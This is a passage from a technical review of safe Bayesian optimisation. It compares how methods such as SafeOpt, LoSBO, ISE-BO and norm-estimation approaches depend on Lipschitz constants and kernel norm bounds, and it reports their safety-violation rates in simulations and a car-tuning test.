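In *Lipschitz Bandits without the Lipschitz Constant*, Bubeck, Stoltz and Yu (2011) recover the better factor by estimating $L$ first. Their algorithm starts with a coarse set of bins and tries random options in each. It finds the largest difference in average reward between neighbouring bins and divides it by the width of a bin to get a slope. After adding a margin for noise, it uses this slope in place of $L$ to choose the final number of bins, then runs an ordinary bandit algorithm on them.

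Averaging can hide a steep but narrow feature. For example, a triangular spike 0.1 high and 0.001 wide has a slope of 200, but in a bin of width 0.1 it raises the average by only 0.0005, which looks like a slope of 0.005. Bubeck and colleagues exclude such functions by assuming that the reward is twice differentiable and that its second derivatives are bounded by some number $M$. The estimate without noise is then at most $7M/m$ below $L$. The algorithm doesn't need to know $M$, but the regret bound applies only after a burn-in of up to

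$$\Big(1+\frac{8M}{L}\Big)^{1/\alpha}$$

rounds, where $\alpha$ depends on how finely the first phase divides the cube. In one dimension, one of their settings gives $1/\alpha \approx 4.87$. The burn-in is then about 44,000 rounds if $M = L$ and nearly two billion if $M = 10L$.

*Contextual Bandits with Continuous Actions* (Krishnamurthy, Langford and colleagues, 2019) shows that, without the extra smoothness, not knowing $L$ weakens the regret guarantee. For one-dimensional problems with rewards between 0 and 1 and $L\ge1$, a learner that knows $L$ can achieve regret of order $T^{2/3}L^{1/3}$. The best guarantee at the same rate in $T$ for a learner that knows nothing about $L$ is $T^{2/3}L^{1/2}$, up to logarithmic factors. For $L = 64$, the factor that depends on $L$ doubles from 4 to 8. A learner that doesn't know $L$ can keep the factor $L^{1/3}$ only by accepting a worse rate in $T$,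 such as $T^{3/4}$.

Their lower bound uses pairs of problems that are hard to tell apart. In one, the best options form a wide region. The other is the same except for a narrow region elsewhere that is better still. A learner that does very well on the first problem rarely tries options outside the wide region, so on the second it finds the narrow region too late. Krishnamurthy and colleagues explain that this doesn't contradict Bubeck and colleagues' result, because the bound in that result also depends on $M$.

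*Polynomial Cost of Adaptation for X-Armed Bandits* (2019) describes a similar contrast when the learner doesn't know the exponent in the smoothness condition. Locatelli and Carpentier proved that such a learner can't match the best cumulative regret for every exponent. It can do so for simple regret, up to logarithmic factors, because simple regret doesn't penalise exploration. A safe search judged by its final recommendation can do without $L_f$ and $L'_g$ for the same reason.

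### A sketch of an adaptive version of M-SafeOpt

Bubeck and colleagues' first phase would be hard to copy in a safe search, because their learner takes readings everywhere. M-SafeOpt needs the rates at which benefit and toxicity rise just above the certified boundary, where it can't yet take readings. The slopes below the boundary may be quite different from those above it.

Another approach is to start with a guess and make it more cautious over time. Bubeck and colleagues describe an earlier method of this kind by Horn (2006), which optimises noise-free functions using an increasing sequence of possible values of $L$. The following sketch applies the idea to M-SafeOpt. It isn't a published theorem, though each step follows from the earlier regret proof.

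Choose positive starting guesses $a$ for $L_f$ and $c$ for $L'_g$. In round $t$, run M-SafeOpt with

$$\hat L_{f,t} = a\,(1+\ln t), \qquad \hat L'_{g,t} = \frac{c}{1+\ln t} .$$

The assumed ceiling on benefit growth rises without limit, and the assumed floor on toxicity growth shrinks towards zero. Their ratio is

$$\hat\kappa_t = \frac{a}{c}\,(1+\ln t)^2 .$$

The adaptive version must also test every $x$ again in each round. In the basic version of M-SafeOpt, an $x$ that the algorithm drops never comes back, so a bad guess in the first few rounds could permanently exclude the best $x$. Losalka and Scarlett suggest retesting to protect against poor values of the constants, and they use it in their own experiments.

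Let $m$ be the larger of $L_f/a$ and $c/L'_g$. If $m > 1$, it is the factor by which the worse of the two guesses is off. Both assumed values are valid once $1+\ln t \ge m$, which holds from round $t_0 = \lceil e^{m-1}\rceil$ on. If both guesses were valid from the start, $t_0 = 1$.

The regret proof works one round at a time. From round $t_0$ on, the assumed values are valid and the algorithm tests every $x$ again, so the earlier bound on $r_t$ applies with $\hat\kappa_t$ in place of $\hat\kappa$. The regret in each of these rounds is at most $(4+2\kappa+2\hat\kappa_t)u_t$. Before that, the regret per round can't exceed $2B_f$, where $B_f$ is the norm bound for benefit, because benefit stays between $-B_f$ and $B_f$ when $k(a,a)\le1$. Since $\hat\kappa_t$ never decreases, adding up the rounds gives

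$$R_T \;=\; O\!\left( B_f\,t_0 \;+\; \Big(1+\kappa+\frac{a}{c}(1+\ln T)^2\Big)\big(U_f+U_g\big) \right)$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$. For any fixed problem with a finite $L_f$ and a positive $L'_g$, the burn-in is a fixed number of rounds, and the unknown constants add only a squared logarithm to the rate. If M-SafeOpt has sublinear regret with known constants for a given pair of kernels, so does this version without them. The doses are safe throughout with the same probability, including during the burn-in, because the certified set doesn't depend on the guesses.

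The squared logarithm matters in practice, since it is about 104 at $T = 10{,}000$. If the norm bound provides a valid $L_f$, the algorithm can keep the ceiling fixed and shrink only the floor, which reduces the factor to about 10. The burn-in then depends only on the guess for $L'_g$.

Guesses that loosen as a power of $t$ also work. If the ceiling is $a\,t^{0.1}$ and the floor is $c\,t^{-0.1}$, their ratio grows like $t^{0.2}$, which is only about 6 at round 10,000. But this choice adds 0.2 to the exponent of $T$ in the regret bound and makes the burn-in last $m^{10}$ rounds.

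| Error in the worse guess, $m$ | Burn-in, logarithmic schedule | Burn-in, power schedule |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 rounds | 1,024 rounds |
| 5 | 55 rounds | 9.8 million rounds |
| 10 | 8,104 rounds | 10 billion rounds |
| 20 | 178 million rounds | 10 trillion rounds |

The logarithmic schedule still works well when the starting guess is wrong by a factor of five, but it is useless for any real trial when the guess is wrong by a factor of twenty. More cautious starting guesses shorten the burn-in but increase the regret in every later round. For example, halving $c$ doubles $\hat\kappa_t$.

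The algorithm also can't detect when the burn-in is over. Safe readings may never rule out a nearly flat stretch of toxicity just above the certified boundary, so the investigators can't calculate $t_0$ from their data. They know that the average regret will eventually fall towards zero, but not whether it has started to. The bound is consistent with the plateau examples, because the constraint in those examples gets flatter as the trial gets longer, so $L'_g$ shrinks and the burn-in can outlast the trial.

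Research on adapting to other unknown constants is more advanced. Krishnamurthy and colleagues cite a 2019 paper by Berkenkamp and colleagues that gives adaptive guarantees for Bayesian optimisation. For safe search, *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) estimates the norm bound $B$ from data and proves that the algorithm using this estimate is safe with high probability. The estimate must be at least as large as the true norm from the start. SafeOpt's $L$ must likewise never be too low, so a schedule that starts with a low guess and raises it later could lead to unsafe actions before the guess is large enough.

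## Can safety be guaranteed without a known Lipschitz constant?

Bad guesses for $L_f$ and $L'_g$ reduce the benefit, but an algorithm can correct them as it goes. Safety can't depend on later corrections, because the investigators need to know, before they give the first new dose, a limit on how steeply toxicity can rise. One group of algorithms uses the norm bound $B$ instead of a Lipschitz constant $L$, and another uses $L$ without $B$. Every algorithm needs some number of this kind to guarantee safety.

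### Why data alone are not enough

Suppose the investigators know that $g$ has a Lipschitz constant but have no value for it. Let $S_0$ be the seed set, including its edge, and compare $g$ with

$$g_K(a) = g(a) + K\,d(a,S_0),$$

where $d(a,S_0)$ is the distance from $a$ to the nearest seed action. The two functions agree on the seed set, and $g_K$ has a Lipschitz constant too, at most $L+K$. Until the algorithm first leaves the seed set, its readings follow the same distribution in both cases. It therefore leaves with the same probability and goes to the same places.

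If $K$ is large, however, $g_K$ is above $h$ everywhere except on the seeds and in a thin layer around them. As $K$ grows, the layer gets thinner, and the chance that the algorithm's first step outside the seed set lands in it shrinks to zero. So if an algorithm leaves the seed set with probability more than $\delta$ when the function is $g$, there is some $K$ for which it breaks the safety limit with probability more than $\delta$. An algorithm that is safe with probability at least $1-\delta$ for every Lipschitz function must therefore stay in the seed set with probability at least $1-\delta$ when the function is $g$.

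Monotonicity doesn't help. If the seed set is dose 0 for every $x$, the distance to it is $s$, so $g_K = g + Ks$ still increases with the dose and satisfies any minimum growth rate $L'_g$ that $g$ satisfies. With toxicity of 0.018 at dose 0 and a limit of 0.3, $K = 29$ is enough to make dose 0.01 unsafe.

Knowing that $g$ belongs to the RKHS of a particular kernel doesn't help either, unless a norm bound comes with it. Fiedler and colleagues note that many kernels have function spaces containing functions arbitrarily close to any continuous function. Such a space contains functions that are almost identical to $g_K$ and can't be reliably told apart from it with finitely many noisy readings. Papers on safe optimisation generally take this impossibility for granted and don't state it as a theorem.

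Methods for estimating $L$ from data exist in global optimisation and system identification, but Fiedler and colleagues reject them for safe search because the readings they need must themselves be safe. The steepest slope in the safe data is only a lower bound on $L$. In the example with toxicity $1/(1+e^{4-8s})$, suppose doses from 0 to 0.1 are known to be safe and the investigators measure toxicity there perfectly. The steepest slope they see is 0.30. If they use that as $L$, the Lipschitz test certifies every dose up to 0.97 as safe, although toxicity at that dose is 0.98.

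### Certifying actions by their own confidence bounds

The Lipschitz-free version of SafeOpt-MC in *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* certifies an action when the model's upper confidence bound for every constraint is within its limit:

$$S_t = S_0 \cup \{\, a : \text{UCB}^i_t(a) \le h_i \ \text{ for every constraint } i \,\}.$$

With a valid $B$, every action tried is safe with probability at least $1-\delta$. The rule uses only the current intervals, so an action can stop being certified as safe when an interval widens, but the seeds always remain certified.

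Without $L$, the algorithm also needs a new way to identify expanders. It can add an imaginary reading at an action, using the most favourable value in the confidence interval, and count how many new actions the updated model would certify as safe. Repeating this for many actions can take a lot of computation.

*Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* gives another reason for dropping $L$, besides the difficulty of choosing it. The kernel already contains smoothness assumptions, which the paper describes as more intuitive to specify than a separate Lipschitz constant.

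A kernel bound can also be tighter than a Lipschitz bound. Take the squared exponential kernel with length scale 0.2 and $B=2$, for which $L=10$ is valid. Suppose noise-free readings show that $g$ is 0 at doses 0 and 0.05. The Lipschitz bound allows $g$ to be as high as 0.5 at dose 0.1. The kernel bound there is $B$ times the posterior standard deviation of 0.084, or about 0.17, because a function with this norm can't turn upwards so sharply after being level. With only the reading at 0.05, the kernel bound would be 0.49, close to the Lipschitz bound. The kernel bound improves because it combines the readings, whereas the Lipschitz test extrapolates from one action at a time.

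The modified version loses the guarantee of full exploration. The paper describes this guarantee as difficult to prove for that version, in which the reach of the model's predictions depends on all the readings together.

The rule still depends on a limit on steepness, now through $B$. For a smooth kernel, a norm bound implies a Lipschitz constant, such as $B/\ell$ for the squared exponential, but a Lipschitz constant doesn't imply a norm bound. For example, $|s-0.5|$ has a Lipschitz constant of 1, but it isn't in the squared exponential kernel's space because it has a corner. With such a kernel, replacing $L$ by $B$ means the user supplies one number instead of two, but the remaining assumption is stronger than a Lipschitz constant alone.

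### Choosing readings for what they reveal about safety

Two later methods certify actions in essentially the same way and restore a proof of exploration. Bottero, Luis and colleagues (2024), in *Information-Theoretic Safe Bayesian Optimization*, call $L$ a difficult tuning parameter and an extra one, since the Gaussian process already describes how $g$ varies. Their algorithm, ISE-BO, never withdraws a certificate:

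$$S_t = S_{t-1} \cup \{\, a : \text{UCB}_t(a) \le h \,\}.$$

This is valid because all the confidence bounds hold in all rounds simultaneously, again with probability at least $1-\delta$.

To decide where to take a reading, ISE-BO considers how much it would reveal about the safety of some other action $z$. If the model gives $z$ a probability $p$ of being unsafe, the uncertainty about its safety is the entropy

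$$H(z) = -p\ln p - (1-p)\ln(1-p).$$

This entropy is 0.69 when $p$ is one half and 0.056 when $p$ is 1%. For each certified action, the algorithm calculates the largest expected fall in entropy at any $z$ and how much a reading at that action would reveal about the highest safe value of $f$. It then tries the action for which the larger of these two gains is greatest. An action near the edge of the certified set is worth trying only while it can still show whether an action beyond the edge is safe.

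Bottero and colleagues define a reachable set that doesn't involve $L$. Starting from a set $S$, they add each action that the model would certify under every possible set of readings for which its confidence bounds are valid and determine $g$ to within $\varepsilon$ throughout $S$. Repeating this step from the seed gives the full reachable set. They prove that, on a finite set of actions, ISE-BO eventually certifies this whole set and learns the value of its best action to any chosen accuracy.

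The proof gives a much weaker rate than SafeOpt's. The number of rounds it shows to be sufficient grows exponentially in $1/\varepsilon$, while SafeOpt's bound contains $1/\varepsilon^2$. This may be a limitation of the proof, since ISE-BO performed about as well as SafeOpt on random functions.

In another test, one function served as both objective and constraint, and it stayed very close to the safety limit over a long stretch. ISE-BO explored past this stretch and found the optimum. SafeOpt here used the model's confidence bounds to certify actions as safe, and used $L$ only to choose expanders. SafeOpt took longer to get past the stretch when $L$ was too low or too high, so a poor $L$ can slow the search even when it isn't used to certify safety.

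Hübotter, Treven and colleagues (2024), in *Transductive Active Learning*, start from a more general problem: how to learn a function in one region from readings taken in another. In safe search, the readings have to come from the certified set. The region of interest consists of all actions that might be safe and might be the best, whether or not the algorithm has certified them:

$$A_t = \Big\{\, a : \text{LCB}^g_t(a) \le h \ \text{ and }\ \text{UCB}^f_t(a) \ge \max_{a'\in S_t}\text{LCB}^f_t(a') \,\Big\}.$$

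Here $S_t$ contains the actions whose upper confidence bound for $g$ is at most $h$. The algorithm samples the action in $S_t$ that most reduces uncertainty about $A_t$, measured by entropy in one version and by total variance in another. Unlike SafeOpt, neither version favours expanding $S_t$ towards actions that can't be optimal.

The analysis splits the uncertainty at an untried action into two parts. One disappears as readings accumulate in the certified set, while the other would remain even if the function's values on that set were known exactly. In the example with two doses, no number of readings at 0 and 0.05 can bring the standard deviation at dose 0.1 below 0.084. The algorithm can certify dose 0.1 only if $\beta$ times this remaining uncertainty fits within the safety margin.

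The resulting theorem guarantees safety with probability at least $1-\delta$. It also guarantees that the recommended action is eventually within any chosen $\varepsilon$ of the best action in the largest reachable set, provided that the removable part of the uncertainty disappears. Hübotter and colleagues prove that this part disappears for common smooth kernels, assuming additional readings bring diminishing returns. Their result extends to continuous domains, but the multiplier $\beta$ still contains the norm of the true function.

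On two synthetic problems and a simulated quadcopter, both versions matched or beat the other safe methods. One of those methods was SafeOpt with the exact Lipschitz constants, so SafeOpt's disadvantage didn't come only from poor estimates of $L$.

### LoSBO: keep $L$ and drop $B$

Fiedler and colleagues make the opposite choice. Their Lipschitz-only algorithm, LoSBO, handles a single function that is both objective and constraint. It assumes that $L$ is valid and that the noise never exceeds a known number $E$ in size. After a reading $y_{t-1}$ at action $a_{t-1}$, it enlarges the certified set to

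$$S_t = S_{t-1} \cup \{\, b : y_{t-1} + E + L\,d(a_{t-1},b) \le h \,\}.$$

For example, let $h=0.3$, $L=2$ and $E=0.03$. A reading of 0.05 at dose 0.1 leaves a margin of 0.22 after the allowance for noise, which permits a step of 0.11. The rule therefore certifies doses up to 0.21.

The safety theorem states that if $L$ and $E$ are valid and the seeds are safe, every action that LoSBO tries is safe. Noise can make the reading at most $E$ too low, so for any newly certified $b$

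$$g(b) \;\le\; g(a_{t-1}) + L\,d(a_{t-1},b) \;\le\; y_{t-1} + E + L\,d(a_{t-1},b) \;\le\; h .$$

This guarantee holds with certainty, with no failure probability $\delta$. It also holds whatever the Gaussian process predicts, because LoSBO uses it only to choose among certified actions. The function doesn't have to belong to the kernel's space, and the user can re-estimate the kernel's length scale or change $\beta$ during the search without affecting safety.

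Fiedler and colleagues point out that the same proof works under weaker conditions. The noise bound may vary with the action and the round, and may differ for high and low readings. The rule can replace $L\,d$ with any continuous increasing function of distance that starts at zero and limits how much $g$ can rise. The proof then covers choices of $g$ that have no Lipschitz constant, such as functions from the rough kernel $e^{-r/\ell}$, which can rise in proportion to $\sqrt r$ over a distance $r$.

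They also suggest doubling the noise bound in some applications. If the true bound is $E$ and an action has $g$ just below $h$, a reading there can exceed $h* even though the action is safe, which might trigger an emergency stop. With $2E$ in the rule, every newly certified action has $g \le h-E$, so no reading there can exceed $h$.

The assumption that noise is bounded by $E$ is restrictive, because normally distributed noise has no finite bound. With such noise, the theorem holds only with high probability. If $E$ is three standard deviations, the chance that at least one of 100 readings is too low by more than $E$ is about 13%, and four standard deviations reduce this to 0.3%.

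The rule doesn't work for yes-or-no outcomes. Suppose $g$ is the probability that a patient has a serious side effect, and each patient is recorded as 1 if they have one and 0 if they don't. At a safe dose, a reading of 0 can be too low by as much as $h$. The noise allowance is then at least $h$, so the rule permits no step. Averaging the results of several patients doesn't solve this, because all of them may be free of side effects by chance. A dose trial would instead need a probabilistic bound on the average.

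LoSBO also lacks SafeOpt's guarantee about reaching the optimum. SafeOpt's proof relies on narrowing the interval at an expander, but in LoSBO a narrower interval does not help certify any points as safe, because the safety test uses one raw reading and the full allowance $E$.

Suppose $h=1$, $L=2$, $g(a)=0.75$, and the nearest uncertified action is 0.1 away. SafeOpt can certify that action once its upper bound at $a$ is below 0.8. If the noise never exceeds 0.02 but the user has set $E=0.1$, the value in LoSBO's test is always at least $0.73+0.1+0.2=1.03$, which exceeds $h$. LoSBO therefore never certifies the action, even though $L$ and $E$ are both valid bounds and the Lipschitz condition would allow the step. Fiedler and colleagues suspect that LoSBO fails to explore properly in some cases, though they saw none in their experiments. They argue that users can often improve poor exploration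 by adjusting $\beta$, but that wouldn't help in this example.

Another version, LoS-GP-UCB, needs no grid. Each reading certifies a ball of radius $(h-y-E)/L$ around the action tried. The algorithm searches each ball for the action with the best GP-UCB score, then tries the best one overall. This makes problems with more variables manageable, and the safety proof is unchanged.

### Several constraints, and a test on a car

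*Lipschitz Safe Bayesian Optimization for Automotive Control* extends the method to several constraints under the name MCLoSBO. Each constraint $g_i$ has its own Lipschitz constant $L_i$ and noise bound $E_i$. An action $b$ is safe to try if, for every $i$, some earlier trial at an action $a$ gave a reading $y_i$ with

$$y_i + E_i + L_i\|a-b\| \le h_i .$$

As in SafeOpt-MC, the trial may differ between constraints. If all the constants are valid, every action satisfies every constraint with certainty. The objective needs no Lipschitz constant, and there is again no guarantee of reaching the optimum.

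The researchers used MCLoSBO to tune the steering controller of an Opel Astra on a test track. One constraint kept the car within 2 metres of its planned path. The other limited how fast it could turn after a simulated one-metre disturbance on a straight, because aggressive controllers that tracked the bends well could oscillate there. In simulation, they estimated the Lipschitz constants from a grid of settings and their knowledge of the system. For the real car, they relied on expert knowledge and what they had learned from the simulations.

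The first run tuned one parameter over 15 iterations and improved the objective by 70%. The second tuned three parameters over 13 iterations and improved on its starting point by about 28%. Neither run violated a constraint. During the tests, faults in the communication protocol sent some false measurements to the optimiser. The method coped with them this time, but a bound on ordinary sensor noise wouldn't cover such errors, so the safety theorem would no longer apply.

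### Can an algorithm learn the norm bound?

If $B$ is too hard to specify, the algorithm might estimate it from data. Finite data give a lower bound. The smallest norm of any function in the kernel's space that passes through a set of noise-free readings $y$ is $\sqrt{y^\top K^{-1}y}$, where $K$ is the kernel matrix. The true function's norm can't be smaller than this, but it can be much larger. If every reading is zero, the lower bound is zero, even if the function has a tall spike between two of the actions tried.

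PACSBO and the algorithm in *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* estimate the norm during the search. Wenzel, Tokmak and Fiedler (2026) point out in *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence* that these methods treat the unknown function as random. Their guarantees therefore depend on the assumed distribution of functions. They don't establish safety for every fixed function with a finite but unknown norm, a guarantee that the impossibility argument rules out. The second algorithm also depends on its norm estimate never being too low.

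Wenzel and colleagues take a different route. They take noise-free readings on finer and finer grids and calculate the norm of the smallest-norm function through each set. These norms rise towards the true one. To find where they are heading, the researchers fit the curve

$$\|s_r\|^2 \approx c - c'\,r^{p}$$

where $s_r$ is the fitted function and $r$ is the largest distance from any point in the domain to the nearest reading. The estimate of the true norm is $\sqrt c$. A second algorithm adds up the changes from one grid to the next and extrapolates the rest as a geometric series, aiming for an upper bound.

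The theory behind this is called superconvergence. If the true function is somewhat smoother than membership in the kernel's space requires, the norm of the remaining error shrinks at least as fast as a power of $r$. Wenzel and colleagues prove this for kernels of finite smoothness, such as the Matérn family, but their proof doesn't cover the squared exponential kernel. The user doesn't need to know exactly how smooth the function is.

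The estimates were very accurate in tests with known norms. For $\sin(2\pi x)$ and the roughest Matérn kernel, the true norm is 4.49880 and the first algorithm gave 4.49859. The paper describes the second algorithm as always giving an upper bound in these tests, but here it gave 4.49873, which is slightly too low. The error is negligible, but it shows that the method doesn't produce a certified bound from finite data. Wenzel and colleagues describe the finite-data step as partly heuristic.

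For safe search, the larger obstacle is getting the readings. The tests used up to 513 points in one dimension and 6,561 in two, spread over the whole domain, and the method assumes that every reading is safe to take and free of noise. This is reasonable when a computer can calculate the function without physical risk, as when Wenzel and colleagues applied the method to a controller whose output they could compute for any state of a simulated chemical reactor. In a drug trial, taking those readings would require giving the unsafe doses first. Wenzel and colleagues leave noisy or restricted readings to future work.

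The method that Tokmak and colleagues published in December 2025 assumes that the norm is known and derives its Lipschitz-type steps from it. It relaxes the assumption about noise instead. The user supplies a noise model that a computer can sample from, and the noise may have heavy tails or vary with the action. In each round, the algorithm draws many simulated noise values and takes the largest as its noise bound.

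The number of draws depends on a tolerance $\nu$ and a confidence level $1-\kappa$. With one function, $\nu=0.1$ and $\kappa=0.001$, the algorithm needs 71 draws in the first round and 158 in the hundredth. According to the theorem, the whole search is safe with probability $1-\nu$ and confidence $1-\kappa$, but the sampling argument limits the chance of excessive noise only within each round. With $\nu=0.1$, the chance that 20 independent noise values all stay within their bounds could be as low as 12%. The confidence intervals need only a bound on the combined size of the noise, which is easier to satisfy, but the proof doesn't derive that bound separately. Tokmak and colleagues also don't prove that the confidence multiplier grows slowly enough for the search to finish in finite time.

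### Which number can an engineer supply?

Fiedler and colleagues argue that engineers can judge $L$ more easily than $B$, the bound on the function's norm. $L$ limits how much an outcome can change for a given change in a setting, which engineers already study in sensitivity analyses and simulations. They can also relate a noise bound to the measuring equipment. The norm has several mathematical descriptions, including a weighted sum over frequencies that penalises rapid variation. These descriptions indicate which functions have large norms, but they don't provide a way to turn practical knowledge into a value for $B$, so it isn't clear what even a cautious value would be.

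The norm also depends on the kernel. The bump $e^{-(s-c)^2/(2\cdot 0.1^2)}$ has norm 1 for a squared exponential kernel with length scale 0.1. If the kernel's length scale is 0.2, the norm is infinite, so no value of $B$ would be valid. The bump's steepest slope is about 6.1 whichever kernel the user chooses.

By contrast, *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* treats $L$ as hard to specify in practice, as do Bottero and colleagues. An unsure user will choose a high value, which can rule out even the first step, as $L=30$ did in the earlier grid example. MCLoSBO's test on the car doesn't settle this, because its constants came partly from simulations and would have been too low if the real car had been more sensitive than the simulated one.

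Much of the disagreement arises because SafeOpt requires both $B$ and $L$. If the user has a trustworthy $B$ for a smooth kernel, it makes sense to drop $L$, which adds little and can do harm. If $B$ is a guess, certifying actions by confidence bounds does not guarantee safety, and LoSBO's assumptions are weaker and easier to check. Since most users can't derive $B$, the case for $L$ is stronger when safety is critical and the noise is known to be bounded.

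Users can also make $L$ less restrictive. Safety requires a limit only on how fast $g$ rises, and that limit can differ between variables. In the dose problem, dose 0 is safe for every $x$, so the search can certify points as safe by stepping only along $s$. It then needs only a limit on how fast toxicity rises with the dose, however sharply toxicity varies with $x$.

The table compares the assumptions and guarantees. All the methods also need safe seeds.

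| Method | Assumption needed for safety | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt | Valid $L$ and $B$, bounded noise | Safe with probability $1-\delta$; finds a nearly best reachable action |
| SafeOpt-MC without $L$ | Valid $B$, sub-Gaussian noise | Safe with probability $1-\delta$; no proof of full exploration |
| ISE-BO | Valid $B$, sub-Gaussian noise | Safe with probability $1-\delta$; learns the reachable optimum on a finite set of actions |
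| Transductive search by Hübotter and colleagues | Valid $B$, sub-Gaussian noise | Safe with probability $1-\delta$; finds a nearly best reachable action if the removable uncertainty disappears |
| LoSBO | Valid $L$ and noise bound $E$ | Always safe; no guarantee of reaching the optimum |
| MCLoSBO | Valid $L_i$ and $E_i$ for every constraint | Always safe; no guarantee of reaching the optimum |
| *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* | Random function, norm estimate never too low | Safe with high probability |
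| Norm estimation by Wenzel and colleagues | Safe, noise-free readings across the domain | Accurate estimate of $B$ in tests; no certified bound from finite data |
| Scenario method by Tokmak and colleagues | Known norm, noise model that can generate samples | Stated as safe with probability $1-\nu$ and confidence $1-\kappa$; no proof that the search ends in finite time |

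## How are the constants chosen in practice, and what happens when they are wrong?

According to Stenger and colleagues, most practical applications of safe optimisation set the confidence multiplier $\beta$ to a constant, such as 2 or 3, instead of calculating it. Fiedler and colleagues knew of no earlier implementation of SafeOpt or its variants that used a theoretically valid value. In the theorems, the multiplier is the norm bound $B$ plus an allowance for noise, so a multiplier of 2 can be valid only if $B$ is below 2, and engineers who choose 2 usually have no value for $B$.

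The kernel's length scale is often a guess too. Some users fit it to the readings during the run, but the theorems assume a fixed kernel, and $B$ is defined only for that kernel. A new length scale also changes the width of every interval. *Lipschitz Safe Bayesian Optimization for Automotive Control* links safety violations in two earlier applications of SafeOpt-MC to such fitting. Many users therefore fix the length scale in advance, but Stenger and colleagues point out that the right value isn't always clear for an unknown function. They cite a 2019 study by Wischnewski and colleagues, who tuned a racing car and reported violations caused by wrong kernel parameters.

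| Shortcut | Where it appears | What the user gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Constant $\beta$ of 2 or 3 | SafeOpt-MC's quadrotor flights, M-SafeOpt's experiments | The safety probability $1-\delta$, and any regret or convergence result that needs valid intervals |
| Kernel fitted during the run | M-SafeOpt's experiments | The same guarantees |
| No Lipschitz constant | SafeOpt-MC's quadrotor flights | The proof of full exploration |
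| $L$, $L_f$ or $L'_g$ from the true function's gradients on a grid | Tests on known functions | Almost nothing in the test, but the method is unavailable for an unknown function |
| $L$ from simulation or expert judgement | Tuning a real car | Guaranteed safety, if the real system is more sensitive than expected |

### How often SafeOpt breaks the limit

To measure the effect of a constant multiplier, Fiedler and colleagues generated functions with known norms in two ways. The first method adds up kernel bumps $\alpha_i k(\cdot,x_i)$ with random heights $\alpha_i$ and centres $x_i$. The second adds up randomly weighted functions from an orthonormal basis of the kernel's space, which tends to produce bumpier curves. The exact norm is easy to compute in both cases, and the researchers rescaled each function to a norm of 10.

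They first tested the intervals alone, using 100 functions from the orthonormal basis of a squared exponential kernel. For each function they simulated 10,000 data sets of 100 noisy readings and checked whether the intervals with $\beta=2$ contained the whole function. On average, the intervals failed on 2,727 of the 10,000 data sets. The standard deviation across functions was 3,882, so the intervals must have failed on most data sets for some functions and on very few for others.

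A failed interval doesn't always lead to an unsafe trial, because the function may leave the interval at an action that the search never certifies. So the researchers also ran SafeOpt. In their sign convention, an action is safe when the function is at or above the limit. They set the limit 0.2 standard deviations below the function's mean, which made part of the range unsafe, and set $L$ 10% above the steepest slope on a fine grid. On one function, SafeOpt with $\beta=2$ broke the limit in 2,862 of 10,000 runs.

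Their corrected version, Real-β-SafeOpt, changes only the multiplier:

$$\beta_t = B + \frac{R}{\sqrt\lambda}\sqrt{\ln\det\!\big(I+\lambda^{-1}K_t\big) + 2\ln(1/\delta)} .$$

The determinant replaces the worst-case information gain with a value that depends on where the search has taken readings. In the earlier example with ten readings at dose 0.2, this formula gives a multiplier of 2.3 instead of 2.4. The improvement is small because most of the multiplier is $B$.

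With the true norm of 10 as $B$ and $\delta=0.01$, Real-β-SafeOpt had no unsafe runs in 10,000 on the same function. When the researchers set $B$ to 2.5, 1,338 runs were unsafe. With a valid bound, the expected number would have been at most 100.

The full comparison used 100 functions, with 10,000 runs of 20 rounds for each function. The final value in the table is the average position of the recommended action on a scale from the safety limit (0%) to the function's best value (100%).

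| Method | Runs that never started | Unsafe runs, average | Unsafe runs, worst function | Final value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt, $\beta=2$ | 1.93% | 3.95% | 28.62% | 88.75% |
| Real-β-SafeOpt, $B=2.5$ (too low) | 3.16% | 0.86% | 13.38% | 88.76% |
| Real-β-SafeOpt, $B=10$ (correct) | 30.40% | 0 | 0 | 82.45% |
| Real-β-SafeOpt, $B=20$ (too high) | 68.34% | 0 | 0 | 76.69% |
| LoSBO | 0.018% | 0 | 0 | 90.90% |

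The guarantee applies to each function separately, which matters because a drug trial has only one toxicity curve. With $B=2.5$, the rate of unsafe runs averaged 0.86% across functions, below the 1% target, but for the worst function it was 13 times the target.

LoSBO, which certifies actions from raw readings, $L$ and the noise bound $E$, had no unsafe runs and the highest final value. It also used $\beta=2$, but only to choose among actions it had already certified, so its narrow intervals couldn't make it unsafe. The researchers set $E$ to twice the true noise bound.

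The comparison shows how well LoSBO works with a good $L$. All the methods used an $L$ computed from the true function, and no test gave LoSBO one that was too low. Each seed also came from the safe interval around the function's best point, so a search that stayed at its seed could still have a good final value.

### Why a cautious norm bound stalls the search

The settings in the main comparison explain why so many runs with a large $B$ never started. The model's noise variance was $\lambda=0.01$, and the noise never exceeded 0.01 in size. Suppose the search spends all 20 rounds on one seed action. The model's standard deviation there falls to about 0.022, and multiplying by $\beta$ gives these half-widths for the interval:

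| $B$ | Half-width after 20 readings | Readings needed for a half-width of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 0.07 | 9 |
| 10 | 0.23 | 110 |
| 20 | 0.46 | 420 |

If $g$ at the seed is 0.3 below the limit, the search can start with $B=10$ but not with $B=20$. Doubling $B$ roughly quadruples the number of readings required. A cautiously large $B$ would only slow SafeOpt down if thousands of rounds were available, but with 20 rounds it can prevent the search from trying anything new.

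Real-β-SafeOpt is conservative even with the correct $B$. None of its million runs were unsafe, though its guarantee allowed up to 10,000 unsafe runs, and almost a third never started. This helps to explain why practitioners prefer a multiplier of 2, but the test also shows how dangerous that choice can be.

### When the kernel is wrong

Fiedler and colleagues also gave the algorithms the wrong kernel. When the assumed length scale was four times the true one, which implied a smoother function than the true one, Real-β-SafeOpt broke the limit even with the original norm of 10. On the worst function, 943 of 10,000 runs (9.43%) were unsafe. The paper also gives a rate of 12.57% over all runs, but an average can't exceed the worst case, so at least one of these figures is wrong.

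When the assumed length scale was a fifth of the true one, both Real-β-SafeOpt and LoSBO found worse actions. Using a squared exponential kernel instead of the correct Matérn kernel, with the right length scale, made almost no difference to performance. Neither mistake could make LoSBO unsafe.

### Estimating the norm bound from random functions

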